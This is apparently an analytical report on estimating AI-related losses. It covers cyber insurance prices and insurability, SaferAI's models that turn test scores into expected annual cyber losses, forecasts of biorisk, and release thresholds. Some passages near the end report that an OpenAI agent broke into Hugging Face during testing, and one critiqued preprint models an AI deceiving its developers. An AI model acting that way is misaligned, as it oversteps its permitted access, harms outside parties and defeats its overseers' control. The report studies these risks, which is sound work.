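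RAND describes several ways such losses could build up. One attack might work against many AI systems, or a model that many firms rely on might fail. AI could also multiply the attacks criminals already make. The least familiar is legal shock, in which a court ruling suddenly makes a common practice unlawful and many companies become liable at once for things they did years earlier. Buying from several AI suppliers wouldn't help if all of them had followed the practice. An insurer also couldn't find this exposure by studying technical failures, although lawsuits over training data are the largest group in RAND's litigation count.

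CyberCube drew a grid of its six event families against 11 types of insurance to find out which policies would pay, and left all 66 squares blank for each insurer to fill in. The Geneva Association, the insurance industry's research body, published a completed grid in October 2025, adapted from Aon's work. It lists 90 of its 112 combinations of risk and policy as "excluded", 13 as "available" and 9 as "limited".

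That grid is less alarming than it looks, because each type of policy covers a narrow set of losses, with or without AI, and a customer needs only one policy that pays. Counting squares also gives a rare loss the same weight as a common one. CyberCube's blank version is probably less misleading, because whether a loss is covered depends on each insurer's wording. Insurers also don't know what their customers do with AI. A scan from outside can show that a company uses Claude, but not whether Claude drafts emails or approves payments.

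### What a price reveals

An insurer that expects to make money has to charge a premium that covers expected claims, expenses and a return on capital, so the premium is a rough ceiling on the claims it expects to pay. Premiums would be valuable information about AI risk if the policies covered the losses that matter.

Suppose a developer has a 1% chance each year of causing a catastrophe and buys $50 million of cover. The insurer expects to pay $500,000 a year for that event, so the fair premium is the same whether the catastrophe costs $1 billion or $100 billion. The total expected loss is $10 million a year in the first case and $1 billion in the second. Raising the limit to OpenAI's reported $300 million raises the insurer's expected payment to $3 million in both cases. Premiums for policies with low limits therefore leave out the losses above the limit, which make up most of the average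 when losses are heavy-tailed.

The price of ordinary cyber insurance is easier to observe, and it has been falling. In early October 2026, Sellers (2026), in *Dimon says AI cyber risk is up tenfold*, contrasted the JPMorgan chief executive's warning with cyber insurance prices that were still falling. Hemenway (2026), in *Global Commercial Insurance Rates Drop 5% in Q3; Signs of Stabilization*, reports that worldwide cyber rates on the broker Marsh's index fell 4% in the third quarter, the 13th consecutive quarterly fall. US rates were flat after a run of declines.

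If expected claims had risen tenfold, an insurer that had been paying out half its premiums would now expect to pay out five times its premiums, and it would not be cutting prices. So insurers evidently don't believe Dimon's figure, at least for the next year's insured losses. Dyson (2026) quotes an underwriter at Markel who had seen AI improve phishing emails and deepfakes but had not yet seen many of the feared mass claims. *Cyber's next phase starts here* (2026), by the reinsurance broker Howden Re, offers some support, reporting that AI seems to be driving a rise in the number of software flaws people find but that the proportion attackers exploit fell in 2026.

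Competition can push prices down even when the risk isn't falling. A Marsh broker told Dyson that the UK market was "a bit of a bloodbath". Insurers reported more claims even as they cut prices. Rates were still above their level before 2019, so insurers may have been giving up profit. When insurers disagree about a risk, the most optimistic one tends to set the price that buyers see.

Cover for catastrophic cyber years best shows the difficulty of inferring risk from insurance prices. Insurers buy "stop-loss" contracts that pay when their own total claims for a year pass a stated level. Howden Re found an average price of $7.23 per $100 of cover on contracts in force in July 2026. If a contract always paid in full or not at all, that price would break even at one payout about every 14 years. After adjusting for exposure, prices at mid-year were down by almost 20%, which would mean bad years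 had become almost a fifth less likely if prices reflected only risk.

Howden Re attributes these prices to buyers' stronger bargaining position after several years without a major cyber catastrophe. But a few quiet years provide little information about the rate of rare events, so the prices are not independent evidence that catastrophe is unlikely.

Prices may also lag behind losses. Howden Re's *Cygenesis* (2026) warns that losses are shifting towards claims by third parties, which take longer to appear, so prices can keep falling while insurers' results get worse. S&P Global's *Soft Market, Hard Reality* says further price cuts could leave insurers paying more in claims and expenses than they collect. Prices in autumn 2026 are decent evidence that AI had not yet greatly raised ordinary cyber claims, but they are nearly useless for judging the risk of a catastrophe larger than anyone's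 policy limit.

### The dispute over insurability

In *Insurance and the Law of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the legal scholars Abraham and Sharkey predict that worries about insuring AI will prove exaggerated or unwarranted. They argue that existing liability policies already cover many AI losses without mentioning AI, and that cover written specifically for AI will start small and grow, as cyber insurance did. They value cyber insurance at $16.6 billion in the United States alone, but that looks like a worldwide total, since Dyson gives nearly $15 billion for the whole world in 2025 and US premiums were about $10 billion. Even at the lower figures, cyber insurance is a large market that hardly existed in 2000.

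The Geneva Association is more doubtful that private insurers can cover generative AI. It applied nine standard tests of insurability, and CSIS reports that generative AI failed three and had problems with five. It failed the test on maximum possible loss because a defect in one model could affect thousands of customers. It failed another because customers know far more than insurers about how they use AI, so careless firms would be the keenest to buy cover and insured firms might become more careless.

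These positions conflict less than they appear to, because they apply to different kinds of loss. Abraham and Sharkey are probably right about chatbots that misquote a refund and software that mishandles a job application. Such claims are numerous, separate and modest, so insurers can learn their cost. The Geneva Association's objection about maximum loss applies to failures that affect many policyholders at once. The history of cyber insurance doesn't resolve that objection, because the market grew partly by excluding the largest losses. Trout and colleagues cite estimates that insurance pays for only 1% to 10% of all cyber losses.

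AIUC wants insurers to share incident data and to test AI systems before covering them, because past claims go out of date within months. Some in the industry dismiss AIUC's warnings as a campaign to sell new products, according to PYMNTS. That suspicion is fair, but testing would be sensible whoever proposed it. The harder problem is converting a test score into a dollar amount.

### Asking insurers to cost a scenario

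Carpenter, Douplitzky-Lunati and Purohit (2026) propose estimating losses before they occur. Under the federal terrorism insurance programme, the US Treasury writes a detailed attack scenario each year and insurers estimate what it would cost. In the 2026 exercise, terrorists crash a cargo plane full of fuel into data centres in Virginia while malware hits a large cloud provider. The Treasury supplies the exact coordinates and tells insurers to assume that cloud service returns within a week. Insurers calculate their losses, how much would fall within their deductibles and how much the government would pay.

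Participation has been compulsory since 2017 for all but the smallest insurers, and at least 90% respond. The programme costs the government between $4 million and $7 million a year. Carpenter and colleagues want a similar exercise for AI, with scenarios such as a huge cyberattack or a bioweapon. They argue that much of the damage would resemble losses that insurers already know how to estimate, whatever part AI played.

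This scenario would be cheap and useful. It would make insurers check for AI exposure in policies that neither explicitly cover nor exclude it, which few seem to have done. But, like the Lloyd's scenarios for cyberattacks and blackouts, it would estimate only the size of a loss. An earlier Treasury scenario put losses from an attack on nuclear power plants at more than $240 billion, but calculating an expected annual loss would still require the probability of such an attack.

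Carpenter and colleagues also expect the discipline of underwriting to calm exaggerated fears by giving less weight to implausible catastrophes. That seems doubtful as long as insurers estimate only costs, because a precise figure for an implausible event could make it seem more likely. The Treasury could ask for probabilities as well, though insurers would have little to base them on. Agreement among hundreds of insurers would also be weaker evidence than it seems, since they would all start from the same assumptions. If exclusions spread, insured losses in the exercise would shrink from year to year while the harm to the public stayed the same.

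### The case for compulsory cover

Trout (2025) would go further and require developers to buy insurance. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* is his analysis of when insurance reduces harm instead of merely paying for it. Insurance weakens a company's reasons to be careful, which economists call moral hazard. Insurers can counter this by inspecting customers, charging careless ones more or refusing to cover them. Harm falls only if the insurer's pressure outweighs the moral hazard, and Trout expects the most improvement where companies already had poor incentives.

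Frontier AI looks like such a case. Liability gives a developer little reason to prevent harm larger than it could pay for. Developers are racing for customers, and each can benefit from safety research that a rival pays for. Trout adds that founders of young companies tend to be overconfident.

An ordinary insurance requirement might achieve little, because insurers competing for customers could cut prices and ask few questions. Trout therefore proposes a narrower requirement, under which developers would have to insure only against catastrophic risks, ideally through a mutual, a single specialist insurer that they own jointly. Each developer would then have a reason to watch the others. The law would bar developers from meeting the requirement through a captive, a subsidiary that insures only its parent. With a captive, no outsider has money at risk, so no outsider assesses the risk. OpenAI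 and Anthropic have reportedly explored captives.

The main precedent is nuclear power. After the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, US reactor operators set up a body to inspect one another's plants and a mutual insurer that rewarded good results with lower premiums. Serious incidents then fell sharply. Trout and colleagues also report that insurers had earlier estimated about one serious accident per 400 reactor-years, that a government report estimated one per 20,000, and that a later study found the insurers' figure to be of the right order of magnitude. For a hundred reactors, the insurers' estimate implies an accident about every four years, and the government's implies one every 200 years.

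This is the best evidence that insurers can price a catastrophe with little data. But reactors stay much the same for decades, and a hundred of them add a hundred reactor-years of experience every year, whereas a handful of AI developers replace their models several times a year. Cyber insurance is a less encouraging precedent. CSIS cites Schwarcz and Wolff, who concluded that cyber insurers competed on price and breadth of cover and did little to improve their customers' security. Trout would avoid this with the single mutual, which would have no competitors to undercut it.

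The mutual would also struggle to raise enough money. If a $100 billion catastrophe had a 1% annual chance, five developers would each owe the mutual $200 million a year for the expected loss alone. Premiums at that rate would take a century to add up to one payout. Trout and colleagues accept that governments would have to provide most of the cover at this scale, with the mutual and catastrophe bonds covering the lower layers. The mutual would still have to price its own layer, and its estimate of the annual probability would be as much of a guess as anyone else's.

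Trout now works for AIUC, which could gain from such a law. Trout (2026) discloses the job in *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance* and notes that the research was finished before the job began.

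## Models that turn AI test scores into annual losses

Developers publish test results for almost every new AI model, but records of losses caused by AI are scarce, so some researchers have tried to calculate expected losses from test scores. The most developed attempt comes from SaferAI, a non-profit that works on AI risk management. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) estimates how much annual damage from cyberattacks would grow if attackers had unrestricted use of an AI model of a given ability.

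Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, give two reasons why SaferAI wanted dollar figures. First, AI companies' safety rules mostly require extra safeguards once a model reaches some dangerous ability, so a company can't use them to work out how much harm a safeguard prevents. Second, a number is easier to prove wrong, because anyone can check later whether damage rose tenfold, but not whether uplift was "significant". *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026), which came out of a workshop, lists SaferAI's work among the few publications the field builds on.

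### Four factors and nine scenarios

SaferAI calculates the expected annual harm from one kind of attack by multiplying four factors:

annual harm = attackers × attempts per attacker × probability of success × damage per success

Suppose 100 groups each make 50 attempts a year, 2% of attempts succeed, and each success does $500,000 of damage. The result is 100 successful attacks and $50 million of harm a year. If AI raises every factor by half, there are 150 groups, 75 attempts each, a 3% success rate and $750,000 of damage per success. Annual harm rises about fivefold, to roughly $253 million, because the four increases multiply. This figure is an ALE for all the victims of one kind of attack, whereas a FAIR analysis would cover only one organisation.

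SaferAI splits attacks into broad stages, such as getting in, spreading to other machines and taking data out. The stages come from MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of intruders' behaviour. An attacker has to succeed at every stage in the scenario, so the probability of success is the product of the chances of passing each one. With six stages and a 52% chance of passing each, 2% of attempts succeed. If AI raises each chance to 60%, the success rate more than doubles, to 4.7%. An expert who estimated each chance at 60% when it was really 52% would overstate the success rate by the same amount.

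Murray and colleagues chose nine scenarios by combining types of attacker, target and method. They grade attackers on a RAND scale from 1 (amateurs) to 5 (the most capable states).

| Attacker level | Scenarios |
|---|---|
| 1 | Phishing and email fraud |
| 2 | Theft of data; sale of stolen logins |
| 3 | Denial of service; ransomware against small firms; ransomware against large firms |
| 4 | Sabotage of small infrastructure sites; sabotage of large ones |
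| 5 | Espionage |

For each scenario, the researchers first estimated the harm if AI gave attackers no real help. They used crime reports, case studies and security companies' data, and one specialist checked each set of figures. One weakness of these baselines is that the share of attempts that succeed is mostly guesswork. More effort could not easily fix this, because attackers rarely publicise their failures and victims often do not notice them.

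### From a test score to an estimate

SaferAI considered 24 cybersecurity tests for AI and used two, Cybench and BountyBench. Cybench has 40 tasks in the style of hacking competitions. BountyBench has 40 real software flaws that companies had paid people to find, and the AI must detect, exploit or repair them. Neither test measures the ability to deceive people, although phishing is one of the nine scenarios.

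Nobody has data on how a Cybench score affects crime, so SaferAI relied on expert elicitation. It showed cybersecurity experts a task and asked them to imagine an AI that could solve this task and all easier ones. The experts then estimated one factor, such as the number of attackers or the chance of passing one stage, if attackers had that AI. They gave a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and their confidence that the true value lay in that range. The experts answered all the questions again after a discussion led by experienced forecasters.

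Collecting expert estimates is slow because one scenario has ten factors and five levels of difficulty, so each expert must make 50 estimates per round. SaferAI invited 43 experts, and the nine who accepted covered only ransomware against small firms. For the other eight scenarios, SaferAI prompted a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, to answer as five specialists with different backgrounds. One human expert checked the answers for implausible values.

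A Monte Carlo simulation then combines the factors, using only one expert's answers in each run. It therefore multiplies a pessimist's high estimate of the number of attackers by that same expert's estimate of damage, which preserves some of the disagreement between experts.

### What the models found

Murray and colleagues calculated results for AI as capable as the best systems available in autumn 2025, which solved 55% of Cybench and 12.5% of BountyBench, and for a hypothetical AI that could solve everything in both tests.

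AI at the autumn 2025 level raised the expected annual loss in seven of the nine scenarios, with the largest increase in phishing. This count is less informative because SaferAI had left out scenarios in which it expected AI to make little difference. The hypothetical AI increased harm further. No single factor explained the increases across scenarios, and AI did not consistently help amateurs more than professionals.

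The two exceptions were espionage and ransomware against large firms, where expected harm fell. The simulated experts thought that AI tools would sometimes mislead skilled attackers or slow them down. But part of the fall comes from how they expressed uncertainty. Suppose that, without AI, an attack most likely does $2 million of damage and could do between $1 million and $20 million. On a PERT curve, the bounded distribution SaferAI uses for quantities, the mean is $4.8 million. A simulated expert who raises the most likely figure by a tenth, to $2.2 million, but gives a range of only $1 million to $6 million, lowers the mean by almost half, to $2.6 million. SaferAI's simulated experts did often give narrower and more symmetrical ranges than the baseline had.

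### Human and simulated experts

Human and simulated experts both estimated the scenario of ransomware against small firms, so Murray and colleagues could compare their answers. The simulated experts' probabilities were within 6% of the humans' on average, but their estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers, were often lower, by up to 70%. If two quantities are each 70% too low, their product is about one-eleventh of the correct value, and the two groups' estimates of total uplift differed by more than a factor of ten in places. Results for the other eight scenarios could be too low by a similar factor, although it is unknown whether the human estimates were right.

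Lorenz and Fritz (2026), in *Scalable Delphi*, repeated the exercise with two other language models, GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.1, and traced one low estimate to the wording of a question. (Fritz also worked on the SaferAI study.) According to the briefing, 30% of victims pay a ransom, and the amount they pay is $550,000. The question was about that amount, but most of the simulated experts multiplied the two figures and started from $165,000. After Lorenz and Fritz clarified the wording, GPT-5.1's answers came within 6% of the human median. The mistaken starting point is 70% too low, which matches the largest gap in SaferAI's comparison. That may be a coincidence, since SaferAI used a different model, but the same misreading could easily have affected both studies.

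Agreement among simulated experts is weak evidence that they are right. When Lorenz and Fritz gave one language model different personalities, its first estimates differed by 2.4 percentage points on average, and by only 0.5 after a round of feedback. Estimates from different language models still differed by 4.4 points. SaferAI's five simulated specialists all ran on one model, so their estimates were probably closer to one independent opinion than to five.

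Human panels are not a reliable benchmark either. In an earlier SaferAI exercise, two groups of experts estimated the chance that an attacker with AI could develop working malware, and their answers differed by 16.6 percentage points on average. If one group gave each of five stages a 60% chance and the other gave each 43%, their estimates for the whole attack would differ by a factor of about five. In the ransomware panel, one expert's figure for attackers with AI was a third of the figure for attackers without it, apparently because the expert had overlooked the baseline.

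### How quickly the tests went out of date

AI models soon passed the level SaferAI had treated as the state of the art. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) puts the best Cybench score at about 93% by July 2026. At that level, the test barely distinguishes between strong models, and factors tied to it are already close to the values SaferAI's experts gave for a hypothetical AI.

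On BountyBench, by contrast, the best score that Anterola and colleagues list is about 11%, close to the one SaferAI used. This may only mean that nobody had published results for the newest models. It still leaves a large gap in any update, because the experts' estimates rose faster with BountyBench scores than with Cybench scores.

A more realistic test, in which an AI has to carry out a 32-step attack on a simulated company network, suggests that ability did rise quickly. Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, averaged 11 steps and never finished. Two models released in April 2026 sometimes completed the whole attack, GPT-5.5 in two of ten attempts and Claude Mythos Preview in six of ten. These results don't measure how often the models would succeed against real companies. Even for the simulated network, six successes in ten attempts are consistent with a true success rate anywhere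 from 26% to 88%.

Anterola and colleagues used this test in their own annual-loss model. They start from an estimate that cybercrime costs the world $500 billion a year, divide it among ten kinds of attack, and conclude that public access to a model as capable as Mythos Preview would add $67.9 billion a year to those losses. The starting figure could be anywhere from $100 billion to $1 trillion, and the added loss changes in proportion, from about $14 billion to $136 billion.

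They chose every other input themselves and present the figure as an illustration. They assume that AI does not help defenders. Almost three-quarters of the extra harm comes from phishing, email fraud and common malware. If defenders' AI prevented half of that harm, the total would fall to about $43 billion.

### An uncertain average is not a bad year

SaferAI's simulations produce a curve showing how uncertain the experts are about the average annual harm. If 5% of the curve lies above $200 million, the experts give a 5% chance that the average is above $200 million. The curve can be mistaken for an annual loss distribution, in which the same 5% would mean a 5% chance that losses in a given year exceed $200 million.

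Like a plain ALE, the result does not distinguish steady losses from rare disasters. If the experts knew that one crime cost $50 million every year and another cost $5 billion once a century, SaferAI's method would give the same result for both, $50 million a year with no uncertainty.

Murray and colleagues blur this distinction when they describe what the method can estimate. In one place they say it can give the probability that annual damage will exceed a given sum, and in another the probability that *expected* annual damage will exceed it. The simulation calculates only the second. To calculate the first, SaferAI would also have to model how attacks cluster, for instance when one flaw exposes thousands of firms at once.

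Even the average may be too low, because every input has an upper limit. SaferAI fits the ends of each PERT curve to the expert's range, so the limit can lie above the highest value the expert thought plausible, but no simulated attack can do more damage than the limit allows. Murray and colleagues accept that damage per attack probably has a heavy tail and recommend modelling the tail separately. If the tail were heavy enough to make the mean infinite, there would have been no finite average for the experts to estimate.

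The factors can also move together. Suppose each of the four factors in the $50 million example is equally likely to be 50% above or 50% below its central value. If they vary independently, the expected harm is still $50 million. If they all rise or fall together, the harm is either about $253 million or about $3 million, so the expected harm is $128 million. SaferAI captures some of this correlation by using one expert's answers at a time, but it draws the values for attackers, attempts and damage independently within each expert's answers.

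Other omissions raise the estimate. SaferAI keeps defences fixed while attackers improve, because it thinks attackers adopt new tools faster than defenders do. It also assumes that attackers can get past the AI company's safeguards. Murray and colleagues suggest adding a multiplier for the chance that the safeguards fail, but they left it out because people could still trick even the best models into helping.

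*Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* describes the outputs of this method as "actionable", but SaferAI's own researchers advise against using the exact numbers for decisions. They think the results are more useful for comparisons, such as which kind of attack to guard against first. An error that affects every scenario equally, such as a general underestimate of damage, leaves those comparisons valid. However, the narrow ranges lowered expected harm in only some scenarios, which makes comparisons between them unreliable, so the rankings also need checking against real incidents.

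### Asking for the parts or the total

SaferAI could have told its experts everything known about an AI model and asked them to estimate how much damage attackers would do with it in a year. Critics of SaferAI's approach expect this to give a more accurate total than asking dozens of questions about separate stages.

Their main reason is that a fixed formula leaves out reactions that a good expert would consider. A profitable type of attack attracts more criminals. Heavy losses make victims spend more on defence, and the easiest targets run out. If losses grew large enough, governments or AI companies would step in. Any of these could change the total more than a better estimate of one stage would. Also, two test scores are a small part of what people know about a new model.

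Critics also distrust the agreement that narrow questions produce. Experts who agree about every part but not about the total must disagree about how the parts combine. The organisers' formula hides that disagreement without resolving it.

SaferAI's researchers reply that experts find narrow questions easier to reason about, and that older research on elicitation also favours breaking a problem up. Two experts answering a broad question may picture different attackers and victims, which makes it unclear whether they disagree about the risk or are answering different questions. Unlike a single total, separate factors also show where the harm comes from, which helps a defender decide whether to spend money on keeping intruders out or on limiting how far they spread.

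They concede that multiplying the answers may lose whatever accuracy the narrow questions gained. They would like to use both methods and check one against the other, but they have not had the time or money to hire enough experts.

Estimating the factors separately also has a statistical advantage if the errors are independent, because high and low errors partly cancel. If four factors are each typically wrong by a factor of two, their product is typically wrong by a factor of about four. But an expert who overrates AI will overestimate all four, and if each estimate is double the true value, the product will be sixteen times the true value. The critics are probably right that a direct question is better for estimating the total, since an expert can allow for whatever the formula omits. SaferAI's method is better for finding weak points. An easy test would be to ask experts both kinds of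 question about something measurable, such as next year's ransom payments.

### Direct forecasts of harm

Direct questions are more common in biology, where there is even less evidence on which to build test-based models. Anterola and colleagues tried to apply their approach to biological weapons and found too little evidence to produce a figure. Most tests cover knowledge and planning, and there are no agreed tests of how AI affects the later, physical stages. *Monte Carlo Expected Threat (MOCET) Scoring* proposes an automated score meant to relate a model's biological abilities to real-world risk. Converting that score into an annual loss would still require a baseline rate of attacks and a cost per attack.

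In *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, the Forecasting Research Institute asked 46 specialists and 22 leading generalist forecasters about the risk of a human-caused epidemic killing more than 100,000 people in 2028. The median specialist put the annual risk at 0.3%. That estimate rose to 1.5% if language models gained several hypothetical abilities, such as matching a top team of virologists at solving laboratory problems.

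If each epidemic killed exactly 100,000 people, those probabilities would imply 300 and 1,500 expected deaths a year. The true averages would be higher, perhaps much higher, because 100,000 is the minimum and the worst epidemics could kill millions. Still, the probability of exceeding a given level of harm is one point on an exceedance curve, and SaferAI's models do not provide that information about bad years.

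In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 272 experts estimated the probability of each level of severity, from negligible to catastrophic, for many AI risks. They did this for two scenarios, one of which assumed practical, cost-effective efforts to reduce the risks. The estimates cover five years, so they need to be converted to annual probabilities. A 10% chance over five years is about 2.1% a year if the risk is constant, which is doubtful for a technology that changes this fast. The severity scale also covers harms such as lost privacy and damage to democracy, which have no obvious dollar value.

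Researchers can rarely check forecasts of this kind, but a randomised trial by Active Site allowed a partial test. The trial measured whether language models improve people's laboratory skills, and forecasters predicted the result. The Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* reports that superforecasters, generalists with a record of accurate predictions, did better than specialists in biosecurity or virology. After seeing the result, most forecasters slightly lowered their estimates of the risk of a major outbreak in 2028.

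The forecasters also thought that if a future trial found a fivefold improvement in skills, an outbreak would become twice as likely. In a formula like SaferAI's, multiplying the probability of one stage of an attack by five would make the attack five times as likely. The two estimates are compatible if a quarter of the original risk comes from people who lack those skills, because 0.75 + 0.25 × 5 = 2. In that case, a model of the novices alone would leave out three quarters of the original risk, however carefully its builders estimated each stage.

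Forecasts moved much closer together after people saw the trial result and one another's answers. This may be partly because people learned from what they saw, but people also tend to follow a group. In the ransomware panel, Lorenz and Fritz found that human experts moved towards the panel's average without mentioning it in their written reasons.

### Weighting experts by past accuracy

SaferAI gives each expert equal weight. The mathematician Roger Cooke developed a well-known alternative, in which experts also answer questions from their field whose answers the organisers can check. Experts get more weight if their answers are well calibrated and their ranges are narrow enough to be useful.

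Suppose one expert expects AI to double the harm from ransomware and another expects it to multiply the harm by ten. Weighting their estimates equally gives an average multiplier of six. If the first expert has a far better record and gets 90% of the weight, the average falls to 2.8.

Specialists forecast the laboratory trial relatively poorly, so a job title evidently does not guarantee accuracy, which is a reason to weight experts' estimates by how accurate they are. But weighting may change little. Lorenz and Fritz used as a comparison a study in which 22 specialists estimated, under Cooke's method, how much melting ice sheets will raise sea levels. The median for 2050 under strong warming was about the same with performance weights as with equal weights. One case is not enough to show whether weighting would help with AI, where experts disagree more about quantities.

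Choosing the test questions would also be hard. Lorenz and Fritz used language models to simulate experts predicting how well AI systems would score on cybersecurity tests. The better models were typically off by only about five percentage points, but their plausible ranges contained the right answer only 39% to 80% of the time. Someone who predicts test scores well has shown knowledge of AI, but may know little about how many criminals will use it. Questions about last year's ransom payments or numbers of attacks would be more relevant.

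### Narrow ranges from guessed inputs

A simulation can make guesses look more certain than they are. A preprint from June 2026 puts the probability that humans lose control of advanced AI by 2070 at 12.8%, with a 90% range of only 11.3% to 14.4%. Answers in one survey it cites for comparison range from 10% to 80%.

The calculation lists six threats, such as an AI that deceives its developers, and gives each a base probability between 10% and 20%. It multiplies each base probability by the failure probabilities of two or three safeguards, then adds up the results. For deception, the base probability is 20% and the three safeguards have failure probabilities of 60%, 50% and 45%, which gives 2.7%. Many of these inputs are inferences from sources that don't contain the numbers themselves. Each input has a range, usually ten percentage points either side for a safeguard, and a computer draws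 values from the ranges 1,000 times.

The resulting range is narrow because the computer draws every input independently, so an unusually weak value for one safeguard is usually offset by a strong value for another. But the same alignment techniques protect against three of the six threats, and if they work badly against one, they will probably work badly against the others. If all the inputs were wrong in the same direction, the same figures would give a 90% range of about 6% to 23%, more than five times as wide. Setting every input to its lowest or highest allowed value gives 4% or 30%. These wider ranges are still right only if the list of threats is complete and the limits of each guess are correct.

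The preprint also gives an expected severity of 1.85 on a ten-point scale if humans lose control, and takes this as a sign that later safeguards would limit the damage. But the formula has already multiplied this figure by the 12.8% chance of losing control. Without that step, the score is about 14, above the scale's maximum, because the calculation adds six consequences, each scored out of ten.

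## Whether loss estimates can guide the release of AI models

Developers of frontier AI use deaths and dollars to describe the disasters they want to prevent, but they base release decisions mostly on what a model can do. Using expected annual loss would tie these decisions more directly to harm, but they would then depend on a probability that nobody can yet estimate to within a factor of ten for the worst events.

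### Harm in the definitions, ability in the tests

The Frontier Model Forum is an industry body whose members include Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Its *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026) compares the kinds of limit a developer could set. A risk threshold caps the likelihood or severity of harm. A capability threshold names an ability, such as carrying out a cyberattack from start to finish without human help. Developers can also set limits on the computing power used in training, or on outcomes such as the automated takeover of a well-defended company network.

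The forum considers risk thresholds the most direct measure, but hard to apply reliably because future harm is uncertain. Computing power is the easiest to measure but a poorer guide to danger. Capability thresholds fall between the two, and most members use them for cyber risk.

The members' cyber thresholds, as of January 2026, contain no sums of money. A model reaches OpenAI's "Critical" level if, for example, it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many hardened, critical systems without human help. Google DeepMind's threshold comes closest to an expected loss. A model reaches it if it can give enough help with high-impact cyberattacks to cause "additional expected harm at severe scale", but the threshold includes no figure for "severe".

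Some of these rules instead use dollar figures to define the harm they exist to prevent. They include Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy (2023), OpenAI's Preparedness Framework (2025) and SB 53, a 2025 California law that requires large developers to publish safety frameworks. The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI (2025), which companies can sign to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act, sets no such figure.

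| Document | Harm to prevent | What the developer tests |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's first policy | Thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars | Capabilities |
| OpenAI's framework | Thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars | Capabilities |
| SB 53 | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of property damage, in one incident | Capability thresholds that the developer chooses |
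| EU Code of Practice | No fixed figure | Tiers of capability, to which the developer may add risk estimates |

None of these documents sets a minimum probability for the harm. SB 53 covers risks that are "foreseeable and material", but doesn't specify how likely a loss must be to count as material. A 1-in-1,000 chance of losing $1 billion is an expected loss of $1 million, while a 1-in-10 chance is an expected loss of $100 million, and the law doesn't settle whether either qualifies. The EU code calls for companies to estimate probability as well as severity, but they may do so in words rather than numbers.

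*Responsible Scaling*, by the think tank IAPS, compared Anthropic's early capability thresholds with numerical limits on yearly risk, which ranged from 1 in 10,000 down to 1 in 10 billion. It judged that Anthropic's thresholds probably allowed more risk than the loosest of these limits. This judgment is uncertain because the comparison requires guessing the probability of disaster at each level of capability.

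Capability thresholds can also miss harm that comes from volume. If a model helps 100,000 fraudsters each steal an extra $20,000 a year, the added harm is $2 billion a year, even if none of them carries out a sophisticated attack. The Frontier Model Forum lists this kind of cumulative uplift as an open question, along with what counts as "significant" help. An expected-loss calculation would automatically include the fraud.

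The thresholds do affect decisions. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI said it had paused parts of the development of a model called Astra after internal tests found large advances in coding and hacking, according to X-Risk Daily's *X-Risk Weekly* (2026). Zvi Mowshowitz's blog post *AI #181* reported that OpenAI rated the model Critical but still planned a wide release. OpenAI has since released the model. The test results were a reason to stop and add safeguards, but they couldn't show how good the safeguards had to be, because that depends on how much harm would remain once they were in place.

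Later that month OpenAI slowed its model development more generally, this time because its agent had broken into Hugging Face, X-Risk Daily reported. The break-in caused little financial loss, so it would hardly have changed an estimate based on past losses. OpenAI was still right to react, because the break-in was evidence of what its agents might do next.

### A release worked through

Suppose a developer has a model that could contribute to a disaster costing $1 trillion, about as much as the worst blackout in the Lloyd's scenarios. For simplicity, assume the only benefit of releasing the model is the $2 billion a year it would earn. The company is worth $100 billion and can't lose more than that.

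| Yearly probability of disaster | Expected loss to everyone | Expected loss to the company, at most |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | $100 million | $10 million |
| 1 in 1,000 | $1 billion | $100 million |
| 1 in 500 | $2 billion | $200 million |
| 1 in 100 | $10 billion | $1 billion |

If everyone's losses are counted, the release is worthwhile only if the probability of a catastrophe is below 1 in 500. Four years without an AI catastrophe are consistent with a wider range of probabilities than the hundredfold range in the table, so the developer can't tell from the record whether the probability is below that threshold.

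A rough loss estimate is enough to decide whether to release a model when the estimate is far from the break-even point. This makes estimates most decisive for the models that people worry about least. For example, if the model could do at most $1 billion of damage a year, the benefit would exceed the loss even if the damage were certain.

Suppose the developer has two advisers. One puts the probability at 1 in 10,000 and the other at 1 in 100. If the developer gives the pessimist more than 19% of the weight, the expected loss is above $2 billion. The decision then depends on which adviser the developer trusts, and the developer has a strong financial reason to trust the optimist.

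**Losses that fall on outsiders.** A company that counted only its own losses would release the model at every probability in the table, because its break-even point is 1 in 50, ten times society's. Penalties hardly change this, since SB 53 caps them at $1 million per violation. Compulsory insurance would narrow the gap, but only for losses up to the policy limit. A company can therefore use an honest probability and correct arithmetic and still make the wrong decision for everyone else.

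Strictly, only the risk that a release adds, its marginal risk, should count against it. If criminals can already use an equally capable model, one more may make little difference. Anthropic's August 2026 risk report covers both absolute and marginal risk, an approach Mowshowitz welcomes in *Anthropic Risk Report*. But marginal reasoning can go wrong when several companies use it.

Suppose two developers have equally capable models and neither has released one. The first release would raise the yearly probability of a $1 trillion disaster from zero to 0.6%. That adds $6 billion of expected losses for $2 billion of benefit, so it fails the test. The second release would raise the probability only from 0.6% to 0.7%, which adds $1 billion of expected losses for the same benefit, so it passes. Each developer can therefore justify a release if it expects the other to go ahead. Together, the two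 releases would add $7 billion a year of expected losses for $4 billion of benefit.

SB 53 partly blocks this argument. A developer may disregard dangerous information from its model if the public can find much the same information elsewhere, but not if the only other source is another company's foundation model. One of Anthropic's early draft thresholds had a different problem. IAPS notes that the threshold required the risk of AI misuse to be about equal to the risk without AI, so it would permit more harm in a world that is already dangerous.

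Withholding a model from the public removes the risk of public misuse but not the risk from the developer's own use of it, so the baseline isn't zero in that case either. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during testing. Anthropic's risk report disclosed Model 2, which only the company's own staff will use and which was somewhat more capable than its best released model at the time.

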